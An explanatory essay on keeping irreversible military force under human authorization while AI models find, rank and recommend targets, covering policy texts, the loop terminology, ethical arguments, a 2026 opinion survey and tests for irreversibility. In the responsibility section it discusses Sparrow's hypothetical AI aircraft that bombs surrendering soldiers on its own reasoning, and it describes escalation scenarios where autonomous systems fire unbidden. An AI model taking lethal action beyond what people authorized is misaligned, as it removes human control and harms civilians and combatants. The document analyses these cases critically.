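# Keeping irreversible military force under human authorization while using evidence from AI models

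## The rule and the steps of a military strike

Armed forces now use AI models to search sensor data for possible targets, to rank what turns up and to recommend what to attack. Many governments, campaign groups and AI companies want a limit on this, and the limit fits into two sentences. A person with the proper authority must authorize any irreversible use of military force, and a person must set that force in motion. AI models may supply evidence for the decision, but they may not take it. (An action is irreversible when no available step can restore what was there before. Killing someone is the plainest case.)

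The principle of human authorization appears in several documents, not a single law, and they vary in their wording and in how binding they are. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compared the main versions in 2026. The US Defense Department wants weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British Ministry of Defence refers to "appropriate human oversight", NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states told a UN expert group in September 2025 that they favour "meaningful human control". All of these rest on the law of armed conflict, the treaties and customs that oblige commanders to attack only military targets, weigh the expected civilian harm and take precautions. That law makes commanders answerable for lethal decisions but, as CNN reported, it sets no explicit limit on which steps of a strike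 militaries may use AI for.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision software, opens with an assurance from the US admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in a March 2026 post that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." But US policy does not ban weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, although some news reports have suggested it does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The rule that humans must authorize force is firmest for nuclear launch. For other uses of force, it is mostly either loosely worded or only proposed.

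### The steps of a strike

Militaries divide a strike into steps in different ways. One common scheme is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) uses four stages: target development, validation, engagement and post-strike assessment. The seven steps below combine such schemes, using an invented case of a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher.

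1. Detect. A drone camera, a satellite or an intercepted signal picks up something that might matter, here a truck parked under trees. Models do a lot of the work at this stage, because sensors produce more footage than people can watch. Project Maven, the best-known US military AI programme, began as a tool for analysing video.

2. Identify. Analysts work out what the object is and whose it is. An image model may label the truck as a launcher and attach a confidence score, and other software may compare its movements with those of known launchers.

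3. Nominate. The truck goes onto a list of proposed targets with a priority beside it. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, cites reports that the Pentagon has used AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran, to locate the targets and to rank them. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described a newer tool for the same step.

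4. Assess the law and the expected civilian harm. A commander and a legal adviser ask whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the harm to people nearby would be excessive for the military gain. Planners also pick a weapon and estimate its effects, which software can help to calculate. The legal judgment is harder to hand over. Assaad and Dorsey write that designers rarely build safeguards for it into these systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible. The reported uses in Iran nonetheless include evaluating whether a strike is legal.

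5. Authorize. A commander with authority over this kind of strike decides that it may go ahead.

6. Activate. A crew launches the missile. Several messages usually pass between the commander's decision and the launch, and software can write and send them: Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count the automatic creation and transmission of execution orders among the things such systems do.

7. Assess the result. Analysts check what the missile hit and whom it hurt, and image models can help them compare the scene before and after. The findings may correct the next strike. They come too late for this one.

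The pace of a strike varies widely. US planners normally need 72 hours to prepare a day's air strikes, while The Cove describes a commander with ninety seconds to approve or reject a single target.

The threshold is the point in this sequence beyond which only a person may authorize or activate the next step. People who agree on the rule can still disagree about where that point is. A proposal from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, would give software more latitude in gathering and classifying information but require immediate human approval to designate a target and to engage it. That puts the threshold at about step three, well before anyone fires, whereas a rule that covered only the firing would let software compile the whole target list without human approval.

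The Pentagon may be relaxing human control over the early steps of a strike. In *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, Amoussou (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on an unpublished targeting doctrine that the department approved in April 2026. Under the older procedures, a human operator starts each action. Under the new doctrine, AI would start some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because software can start an early step, such as opening a file on a truck, without striking anything.

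### Evidence, authorization and activation

Model evidence is anything a model contributes to a decision, such as a detection, an identification, a score, a summary or a recommendation. Authorization is a decision to allow a particular use of force, made by someone with the authority to do so. Activation is the physical or digital step that sets the force in motion. In the case of the truck, the launcher label is evidence, the commander's approval is authorization and the launch is activation. The first US directive on the subject, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), similarly distinguished people's roles when it placed duties on those who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" such weapons.

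The distinction matters because a military can satisfy one half of the rule and fail the other. For example, a soldier may press a launch button because of a software-generated order that no commander considered, or a commander may properly approve a strike but let a machine choose when to fire.

It matters even more for an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. The order of events changes because a person authorizes and activates the weapon before it finds its target. The commander might have approved "any radar in this valley for the next two hours", with no particular radar in mind. A human decision therefore precedes the attack, but it may not be about the specific target.

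A decision-support system only gathers information, ranks options or makes recommendations for a person who formally decides. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, separates descriptive uses (organizing data from many sensors), predictive uses (estimating what will probably happen) and prescriptive uses (advising a course of action). A map of vehicle positions and an instruction to hit vehicle 14 can both come from "decision support", but the map leaves the officer much more to work out. The word "support" also deserves some suspicion. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, keep the term because it is widely used, but do not assume that the software helps the person deciding.

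The engineering difference between a system that needs a person's authorization to attack and one that doesn't can be very small. In a 2011 doctrine note, which Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes at length, the British Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports its finds to a supervisor, who may then authorize an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors. The aircraft, the sensors and possibly the recognition software would stay the same, but the software's output would go to the weapon instead of a person. The ministry thought this arrangement would also be legal, provided the system could properly assess the legal principles, though it expected that to be very difficult in cluttered places such as cities.

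### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, officials and engineers describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. US policy calls weapons of this kind semi-autonomous, because they engage only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. These include "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target a person chose.

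With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, a power Bode describes as a veto with a time limit. This arrangement is usually found in air defence, where incoming missiles leave little time to deliberate. In the 1980s, the American Patriot and Aegis systems could already engage missiles automatically once operators had switched that function on. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the engagement. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight.

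All three terms describe the end of the sequence and don't specify who or what made the earlier choices. Bode's account of a human in the loop covers both an operator who considers a specific target and one who picks from a list.

The Cove's ninety-second case shows how much of the work behind a strike a commander may not see. At 0247, an Australian commander receives a recommendation from a model supplied by an ally. The target is one of seven on a list, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. An allied intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits, but the commander has never met anyone in it. The legal adviser has thirty seconds. The commander asks the adviser one question and the allied cell another, then authorizes the strike.

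A human was in the loop there by any definition, since the commander asked questions and could have refused. But the commander could only say yes or no to one item. If the model had sifted 10,000 detections (an invented number) to produce that list of seven, it would have excluded 9,993 that the commander never saw and framed the one choice that remained. Bode warns that a person in this position can become "ornamental". Article 36 (2015) had made the same complaint more bluntly a decade earlier, arguing that control must amount to more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

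### From autonomous weapons to decision support

The policy debate began with the weapons themselves. On 21 November 2012, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, two days after Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic released a report of their own. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) called the directive the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive allowed semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised autonomous ones for defending bases and vehicles against sudden attack, so long as the supervised weapons did not select people as targets. It allowed most other lethal uses only with approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost its radio link, it was not allowed to select and attack targets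 that no authorized operator had chosen.

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a small British organization that works to limit harm from weapons, which used it in an April 2013 critique of British policy. A minister had just told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control", while the ministry's doctrine note treated an attack without human authorization as potentially lawful. Article 36 reasoned that a person always sets some parameters for an autonomous weapon, so requiring only "control" would rule out almost nothing. It asked instead for meaningful control "over individual attacks". Under this standard, people must have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those people must be accountable for the outcome.

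That November, Article 36 took the phrase to Geneva in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), addressed to diplomats working under the UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. Talks on autonomous weapons began under that treaty the next year. The phrase caught on, but UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so one speaker might mean control of a weapon system and another control of a single strike. A government can accept control of the system and still reject a human decision on each attack.

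For about ten years, most of the attention went to weapons that fire by themselves. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus overshadowed other military uses of AI that may matter more. The wars in Ukraine and, from October 2023, in Gaza brought reports of software that helped people find and choose targets, which does not require such a weapon. Users of the US system Maven also experimented with its video tool and began using it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey point out that an earlier legal review might not cover this use. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one Army corps was using Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025.

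It also fell largely outside Directive 3000.09, the rule written for such weapons, which does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Lawmakers took up that gap in June 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, out of concern about how AI might generate target lists. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate committee's draft, which would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute for military AI as well as for autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues for treating the software that links sensors to shooters as a weapon system in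 its own right, a view that would make the list of seven targets part of the weapon.

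## The arguments for and against reserving irreversible force to humans

If no later step can repair a mistake, it makes sense to check before acting. Simple arithmetic shows when the check is worth the delay. In the earlier example of the truck under the trees, p is the chance that the truck is a lawful target, B is the gain from hitting it if it is, and L is the loss if it isn't (for example, if it is a farmer's truck with the farmer inside). The commander can strike now or wait for a check. Suppose for the moment that the check is perfect, and that a share d of the gain remains after the delay, since the truck may drive off or fire its rockets in the meantime.

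Striking now is worth pB − (1−p)L. Waiting is worth dpB, because after a perfect check the commander hits only lawful targets and avoids the loss L. With the invented values p = 0.9, B = 10 and L = 50, striking now is worth 9 − 5 = 4. Waiting is worth 6.3 if d = 0.7, so the commander should wait, but only 2.7 if d = 0.3, so the commander should strike. The two options are equal when d is about 0.44. In general, waiting is better when the expected harm it prevents, (1−p)L, is larger than the expected gain it gives up, (1−d)pB.

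Irreversibility makes L larger. If the commander were only jamming the truck's radio, a mistake could be undone by switching off the jammer, and L might be 1 instead of 50. Acting at once would then be worth 8.9, and even the less harmful delay would not be worthwhile. But waiting can also have irreversible results, since the truck could fire its rockets and kill villagers while analysts take a second look. The formula accounts for this with a low d, which is easy to overlook if one thinks of waiting as the safe choice.

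Real checks also miss things. Suppose the check catches only half of the unlawful targets but never rejects a lawful one. With d = 0.7, waiting is then worth 6.3 − 2.5 = 3.8, slightly less than striking at once. In this example, a reviewer has to catch about 54% of the unlawful targets before waiting becomes the better choice. Automation bias makes that rate hard for human reviewers to reach, because it is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong.

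In this calculation, a second drone with a different sensor or a separate model could do the checking instead of a person. If a machine checks faster than a person, d goes up, and if it also catches more errors, the machine is the better choice. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to check before acting, but requiring a person to do the checking needs a further argument. The main arguments concern responsibility, human dignity and the danger that machines will escalate a conflict faster than anyone can stop it.

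### Responsibility

The best-known argument about responsibility comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots* (2007; not Article 36's critique of British policy with the same title), he argued that fighting a just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He wrote that killing enemies when nobody is answerable treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were.

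He imagined an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI bombed them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and the case raises the question of whom a court should try when an AI does it.

The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, it will also make choices that the programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow thought blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

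Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepted this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander would be answering for the weapon's choice.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself, but punishing it would require it to suffer in a way people could take seriously. A machine capable of such suffering would matter morally as much as a soldier does, which would defeat the point of sending it to war. Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to bear responsibility. He concluded that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

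The argument applies only to weapons with a lot of autonomy, and Sparrow conceded that those in service in 2007 were like other long-range weapons that can go astray. But he also saw that having a person make the final decision does not remove the problem of who is responsible. He described a cockpit display on which an AI has already sorted radar contacts into friends and enemies. If an icon is wrong and the pilot fires, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. An officer working from a model's target list is in much the same position.

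Simpson and Müller (2016) gave the main reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They started with the child soldiers of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel force in central Africa that abducted children and armed them. They thought its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants were clearly responsible for the killings that followed, because it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who is not competent to use it. They thought the same was true of giving weapons to nearly autonomous robots.

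They then compared a robot weapon to a bridge. An engineer must build the bridge to a required standard, an official must inspect it, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge that was properly built, inspected and used, nobody is to blame. For a weapon, public authorities would set how reliably it must attack only combatants, engineers would build it to that standard, and commanders would use it only in the conditions the standard was written for.

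There would still be some wrongful deaths for which nobody deserved blame. Simpson and Müller accepted this only if the weapon exposed civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and only if that risk was as low as the technology allowed.

One objection is that robot weapons shift risk unfairly, because one side's soldiers stay safe while the other side's civilians face a new danger. Simpson and Müller took this seriously, since a policy can save lives overall and still be unfair. They borrowed an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. Another reduces the deaths to 11, but only by making the risk five times higher for one million people. Many would reject the second policy although it saves more lives. Simpson and Müller answered that robot weapons need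 not be unfair in this way, because if civilians are safer than they would have been facing human troops, nobody has been made worse off to protect the soldiers.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible for what such weapons do. However, it depends heavily on whether the civilians really are safer, so a military that hasn't measured the risk cannot use Simpson and Müller's argument. They called whether civilians are safer a deep and difficult question, and cited one roboticist who expected the answer to be yes and another who expected no.

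A simpler proposal, from Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, is for a person of sufficiently high standing to volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. The relatives would then know who is responsible, but they still wouldn't be given reasons, which Sparrow thought they were owed as well.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarizes several such failures, which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to others, no explanation from public institutions to citizens, or nobody aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. A blank cheque only provides someone to blame. A human approver could do more, but won't necessarily. The commander in The Cove's ninety-second case could take the blame for a bad strike, but would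 struggle to explain why the model had ranked that target so highly. The responsibility argument therefore supports authorization by someone who understands what they are approving, and gives very little support to a signature from someone who doesn't.

### Dignity

Some people think it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill even if someone could always be held accountable for the deaths. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* for the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns (2013) asked readers to assume that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average. He wrote that letting them decide whom to kill might still be inherently wrong, and that if it is, no level of technical competence can justify using them. In his view, a human being has to make the decision and take moral responsibility for each life lost.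 The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2013) highlighted his statement that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death.

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) drew a stricter rule from human rights and the laws of war. Under this rule, nobody may give a machine the power to start using lethal force unless a human has determined, "in each and every case", that the force is morally and legally legitimate. Human Rights Watch has added that the algorithms in such weapons reduce people to data points.

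Heyns meant this to protect enemy soldiers as well as civilians. A lower error rate does not answer the argument, because the wrong lies in how the decision is made and would remain even if the machine picked the right target. That also makes the argument hard to test, so its critics have mostly looked for weapons people already accept that seem just as bad. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, set out the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings, then objected that such weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones illusory.

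The reply has a point, since an artillery crew shelling a map square at night does not consider each man in it. Sparrow could answer that in his 2007 paper he condemned anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. He can consistently reject both mines and autonomous weapons. Artillery is harder for him to address, because the same reasoning would seem to condemn much ordinary shelling.

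The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have argued that nobody can write moral reasoning down as code and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejected both their argument and Sparrow's, and concluded that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanize the people doing the killing as well as their targets, because official authorization and routine wear down moral restraint and the technology strengthens both effects. Researchers could look for evidence of this. But routine can set in just as easily when an officer approves forty names a day from a list. In *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, UN News quoted Heyns as saying that taking any human life "deserves as a minimum some deliberation",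 and an officer who clicks "approve" without thinking doesn't meet that standard either.

The dignity argument also covers less than a rule about irreversible force would. Heyns (2017) noted that autonomous weapons could attack objects, but limited his concern to their use against human beings. Destroying an unstaffed radar station may be permanent, and shooting down an incoming missile certainly is. Neither kills anyone, so a human-only rule for those actions needs a different justification.

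### Escalation

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs sped up a fall in the US stock market that took about 1,000 points, or 9%, off the Dow Jones index. Asaro used this "Flash Crash" as an analogy for what autonomous weapons might do. Systems that can start using force on their own could begin or widen a conflict that no political leader had chosen. Erskine and Miller (2026) wrote in *Computer says, “war”* that this could happen if autonomous submarines or aircraft reacted to one another, or if software responded automatically to a cyber attack. For example, a patrol drone might turn sharply near a rival state's drone. The second drone's software could classify the turn as an attack and fire, and a coastal battery could fire back, with every system working as designed.

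A person can break such a chain by asking whether the situation makes sense, or by phoning the other side. Supervising the system with the power to stop it may not be enough. Heyns pointed out that a robot's decisions can take nanoseconds and may rest on information the supervisor cannot see, so a human who is officially on the loop may in practice be out of it. Because a veto may come too late, the danger of escalation is a reason to require human approval before the first shot.

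But much of what the person contributes is delay, which software can also provide. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and a military could program a similar pause. People are also not reliably cautious about war. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, called the human record in judging the prospects of war "dismal". Throughout history, leaders have overestimated their chances, and they have started some wars out of revenge or fear. In 2022, both Russian and Western experts widely predicted that Russia would quickly overwhelm Ukraine.

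Renic nevertheless thought that AI would make these decisions worse, because wars differ too much for patterns in old ones to help much in predicting the next, and because a percentage can make leaders overconfident. Erskine and Miller worried that leaders would mistake a model's fluent output for reasoned judgment and defer to it, in which case software could help start a war even though a human signed every order.

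The evidence for this danger is thin, consisting of an analogy from finance and some plausible scenarios. But the possible loss is so large that even a small chance of it matters a great deal. The argument is strongest for actions that could start a war or bring another country into one, and weaker for one of many strikes in a war already under way.

### The case for letting machines act

Heyns called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons, but he presented the opposing case fairly. He noted that its supporters compare a robot with the human who would otherwise decide, which is "not always a very high standard". A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once in order to survive. A robot can risk moving closer and fire only if someone fires at it. If machines could follow the laws of war better than people do, there might even be a duty to use them, much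 as some human rights groups have argued that armies with "smart" bombs should use them instead of cruder ones.

A human-only rule is harder to defend if machines make fewer mistakes than people. Suppose human crews wrongly hit civilians in 5 strikes out of 100 and a machine does so in 2 (both figures are invented). Requiring human crews would then mean 30 more wrongful strikes per 1,000. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the general point that restricting autonomous weapons is itself ethically problematic if they would kill fewer innocent people. Anyone who holds the dignity argument in its full form has to accept those extra deaths.

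A more practical answer is that a weapon's average performance can hide poor performance on particular tasks. Heyns thought that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the legal requirements, while one that had to tell a fighter in plain clothes from a civilian carrying a large piece of metal might not. Software has improved a great deal since 2013, so machines can surely handle more tasks now, but a weapon could still have an excellent overall record and be terrible at recognizing surrender.

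Holding fire can also lead to deaths. When a missile is seconds from a ship, a rule that made the crew wait for a considered human decision could kill them. Sparrow himself expected that some kinds of combat would leave too little time for a person to decide. He added that the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor is an obvious target for an enemy, and that once one country can do without human oversight, the others will have a powerful incentive to follow. These pressures are greatest in missile defence and air combat. They justify speed much less when the target is a man whom analysts have followed for sixteen hours.

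On the most promising opposing argument, a person must be responsible for the use of force but need not approve each engagement. A commander can set limits before activating the weapon, such as the type of target, the area, the time and the number of shots. For example, the order might be "any radar in this valley for the next two hours." The commander is then responsible for the choice of limits, as an artillery officer is responsible for the decision to fire. The measures Heyns thought worth considering included assigning responsibility before use, recording what the weapon does and reviewing the footage after every lethal use. With those in place, investigators could find out what happened and would know whom to question.

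Letting a commander approve a class of targets in advance, within set limits, works well for keeping the commander responsible, as long as the limits are tight enough for the commander to foresee what the weapon will hit. It helps somewhat with escalation, because the limits can keep a weapon away from a border or bar it from firing on a neutral country's forces. But two rival militaries would write their limits separately, and nobody would have tested how the two sets interact. This approach fails Asaro's test because no human judges each case. It might meet Heyns's looser demand for a human being "somewhere" who takes responsibility for the deaths, although a commander who has approved a whole class of targets does not know whose lives are at stake.

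Limits set in advance can also fail in practice when the situation changes. If a school bus stops beside one of the radars in the second hour, a person approving each engagement might see it, but the commander who set the limits could not have. A shorter time and a smaller area make this less likely but cannot rule it out. Limits set in advance therefore look like a reasonable substitute for individual approval when the targets are radars at sea, but a poor one when they are people in a city, provided that the person approving each engagement has enough time and information to notice such a change.

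### What the public thinks

The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), framed the ethical question partly as whether "the dictates of the public conscience" can allow computer-controlled processes to replace human decisions on force, so public opinion has some bearing on the debate. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, reported an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling company Ipsos ran it between 28 January and 2 March 2026.

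Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were lethal and three were not, and the AI's degree of independence varied within each group. A separate set of questions measured whether people objected to lethal autonomy on principle. The table gives average answers from some of the countries.

| Country | AI identifies targets for future air strikes | AI suggests attacks during combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide life and death without human control |
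|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but its average score fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom. Target identification scored noticeably higher. The public in these countries seems fairly comfortable with models that supply evidence for a strike, but less so with models that carry one out.

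Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes went with support for the six uses taken together. Seeing AI as good for society was most strongly associated with support. Each extra point on that seven-point scale went with 0.45 points more support, while an extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17 points more. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support for the six uses together (−0.01), but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system when the researchers examined that use separately, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they expected other countries to use it too, though the survey cannot show why.

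The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. Germans agreed very strongly that machines should never decide life and death without human control, yet on average they rated a weapon that kills "without human intervention" just above the middle. The question described a defence system, which may have made it sound more acceptable. Some people may also have felt that whoever switches the system on is in control of it, which is the argument for limits set in advance, but the survey had no question about this. Many people had no opinion, and about a third of the French respondents did not rate the autonomous weapon.

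A government can use results like these to judge which rules its voters would probably tolerate. The results are not evidence about whether machines make fewer mistakes, because respondents were given no error rates and were not asked whether better performance would change their minds. A majority also cannot settle whether a practice wrongs the people it kills. The survey covered internet users in nine places, none of them an active war zone, so it did not measure the views of Ukrainians, who have far more experience of these weapons than most respondents.

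## Deciding which actions count as irreversible

A rule about irreversible force only works if the people applying it can tell which actions are irreversible. An action is irreversible if no available step can restore what was there before, but "available" and "restore" are both hard to define. An officer who blows up a bridge cannot undo it, although the other side may rebuild the bridge in a year. Repairs also cannot undo what happened in the meantime, such as the death of a hospital patient whose ventilator stopped during a power cut.

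It helps to ask separately whether anyone can still call an action off and whether anyone could repair its effects. A crew can often call off a missile in flight, but nobody can undo a death it causes.

### Effect, scale and position in the chain

Most people would start with an action's effect and require a human decision whenever it could kill someone or destroy something. This rule covers the cases that worry people most, but governments disagree about which effects count. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force" (kinetic force physically strikes its target). China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) would focus the UN talks on weapons with a lethal payload. A system that automatically disabled radars with microwaves would therefore fall under the American directive but not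 the Chinese proposal.

Whoever applies the rule also has to predict the effect. CSIS's *Space Threat Assessment 2018*, a survey of ways to attack satellites, describes lasers that can dazzle a sensor temporarily or blind it permanently. Microwave weapons can make a satellite's processors restart or, at higher power, damage them permanently. An approved list of "reversible weapons" would therefore be of little use. The officer has to classify each planned use, at a particular power, by the worst result that is reasonably likely.

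Some attacks have effects beyond their target. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counted 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 were still in orbit. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports the foundation's finding that armed forces were using only non-destructive means against satellites in current military operations. This may reflect restraint, but it could also be because jammers are cheap and hard to trace.

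A threshold can depend on scale instead. The draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June 2026 would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as the Arms Control Association reported. That rule is easy to apply because it is clear which weapons are nuclear. Scale works badly as a threshold for non-nuclear weapons. If a rule required human approval only for strikes expected to kill more than ten people, a machine could carry out repeated strikes without approval as long as each was expected to kill ten or fewer.

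Risk of escalation is a better measure for some actions that destroy nothing, such as flying an unarmed drone over a rival's naval base. It also covers small attacks that could start a war, such as sinking one patrol boat. But someone has to predict how the rival will react, and leaders have a poor record of doing so. This test also misses a wrongful killing that no foreign government cares about.

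The remaining option is to fix the threshold at a step in the chain, such as nomination, authorization or activation. Auditors would probably prefer this option, because they can check who took each step without predicting anything. China reasons this way when it argues that a reconnaissance drone's autonomy raises no humanitarian concern because it plays no part in the "killing chain". But information from such a drone may lead to someone being killed.

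An action's position in the sequence of steps also doesn't show what is at stake, since strikes on an empty depot and an occupied house go through the same steps. Position works better when combined with scale. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would bar the use of AI in nuclear targeting, which comes before the launch decision. The committee left that ban out.

### The last point of recall

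Another way to set the threshold is to find the last moment when someone can stop the action. If a munition flies for 12 minutes and accepts an abort command until 60 seconds before impact, it crosses the threshold 11 minutes after launch. Without a radio link, the same munition crosses it at launch.

The crew cannot use all 11 minutes, because turning new information into a command takes time. Suppose analysts need two minutes to spot a school bus near the target, tell the officer and send the abort signal. If the bus appears after minute 9, the signal will arrive too late, even though the munition accepts commands until minute 11.

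The link may also fail. If an enemy jams it at minute 4, the crew can no longer stop the strike, and nobody could have known at launch that this would happen. Depending on its design, the munition might then crash or continue to its target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a "last mile" module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that allows a drone to hit its target after losing communications. This is useful against Russian jamming, but it also means that planners who expect jamming should treat the launch as the last point at which they can recall the drone.

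The length of the recall window also does not show whether a human is in the loop or only on the loop. The munition could be set to turn away unless someone confirms the target, or to attack unless someone aborts. The crew has 11 minutes either way, but in the second case a distracted supervisor can let a strike happen by doing nothing.

Whether a munition can still be recalled is a good test for finding the deadline for a human decision, but it misses harm that comes before then. An enemy who sees the launch on radar might fire back three minutes after launch, while the munition can still be recalled. A rule based on recall alone would let software launch the munition as long as a person could still stop it.

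The type of weapon does not determine where the deadline falls either. A rule for "loitering munitions" would treat the following three weapons alike, though Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a different operator role for each. With earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, operators did most of the piloting and had to give up control only for the final dive. Anduril's Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator reportedly has to approve the attack. Russia's V2U can reportedly choose and attack targets with no operator involved.

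### Seven hard cases

The table combines several tests because no single one is enough. It classifies an action as irreversible if, once it can no longer be called off, it could plausibly kill someone, cause damage that can't soon be repaired, or provoke an armed response. These classifications are judgments, and different facts would change some of them.

| Action | Classification | Last point of recall | Reason |
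|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a surveillance drone | Reversible in most places | Before it enters a rival's airspace | The drone can turn back, but the rival may already have fired at it |
| Jamming | Usually reversible | Before anyone comes to harm from the lost signal | Signals return when the jammer stops, but an aircraft that crashed without navigation does not |
| Cyberattack on a power grid | Irreversible unless planners have good evidence otherwise | Before the code runs | It may ruin equipment, and a blackout can kill people |
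| Laying mines | Irreversible | When the crew arms the mines and leaves | Whoever steps on a mine sets it off, perhaps years later, and nobody decides anything at that moment |
| Loitering munition | Irreversible | At the abort deadline, or at launch if it has no reliable link | It explodes, and often kills |
| Defensive interceptor | Irreversible, but suitable for authorization in advance | At launch, or a few seconds later if it accepts an abort command | It normally destroys only a weapon, but a mistake could bring down an aircraft with people aboard |
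| Adding a name to a target list | Reversible only if later reviewers really do remove names | When the strike on that person passes recall | Deleting a name is easy, but reviewers may not notice that they should |

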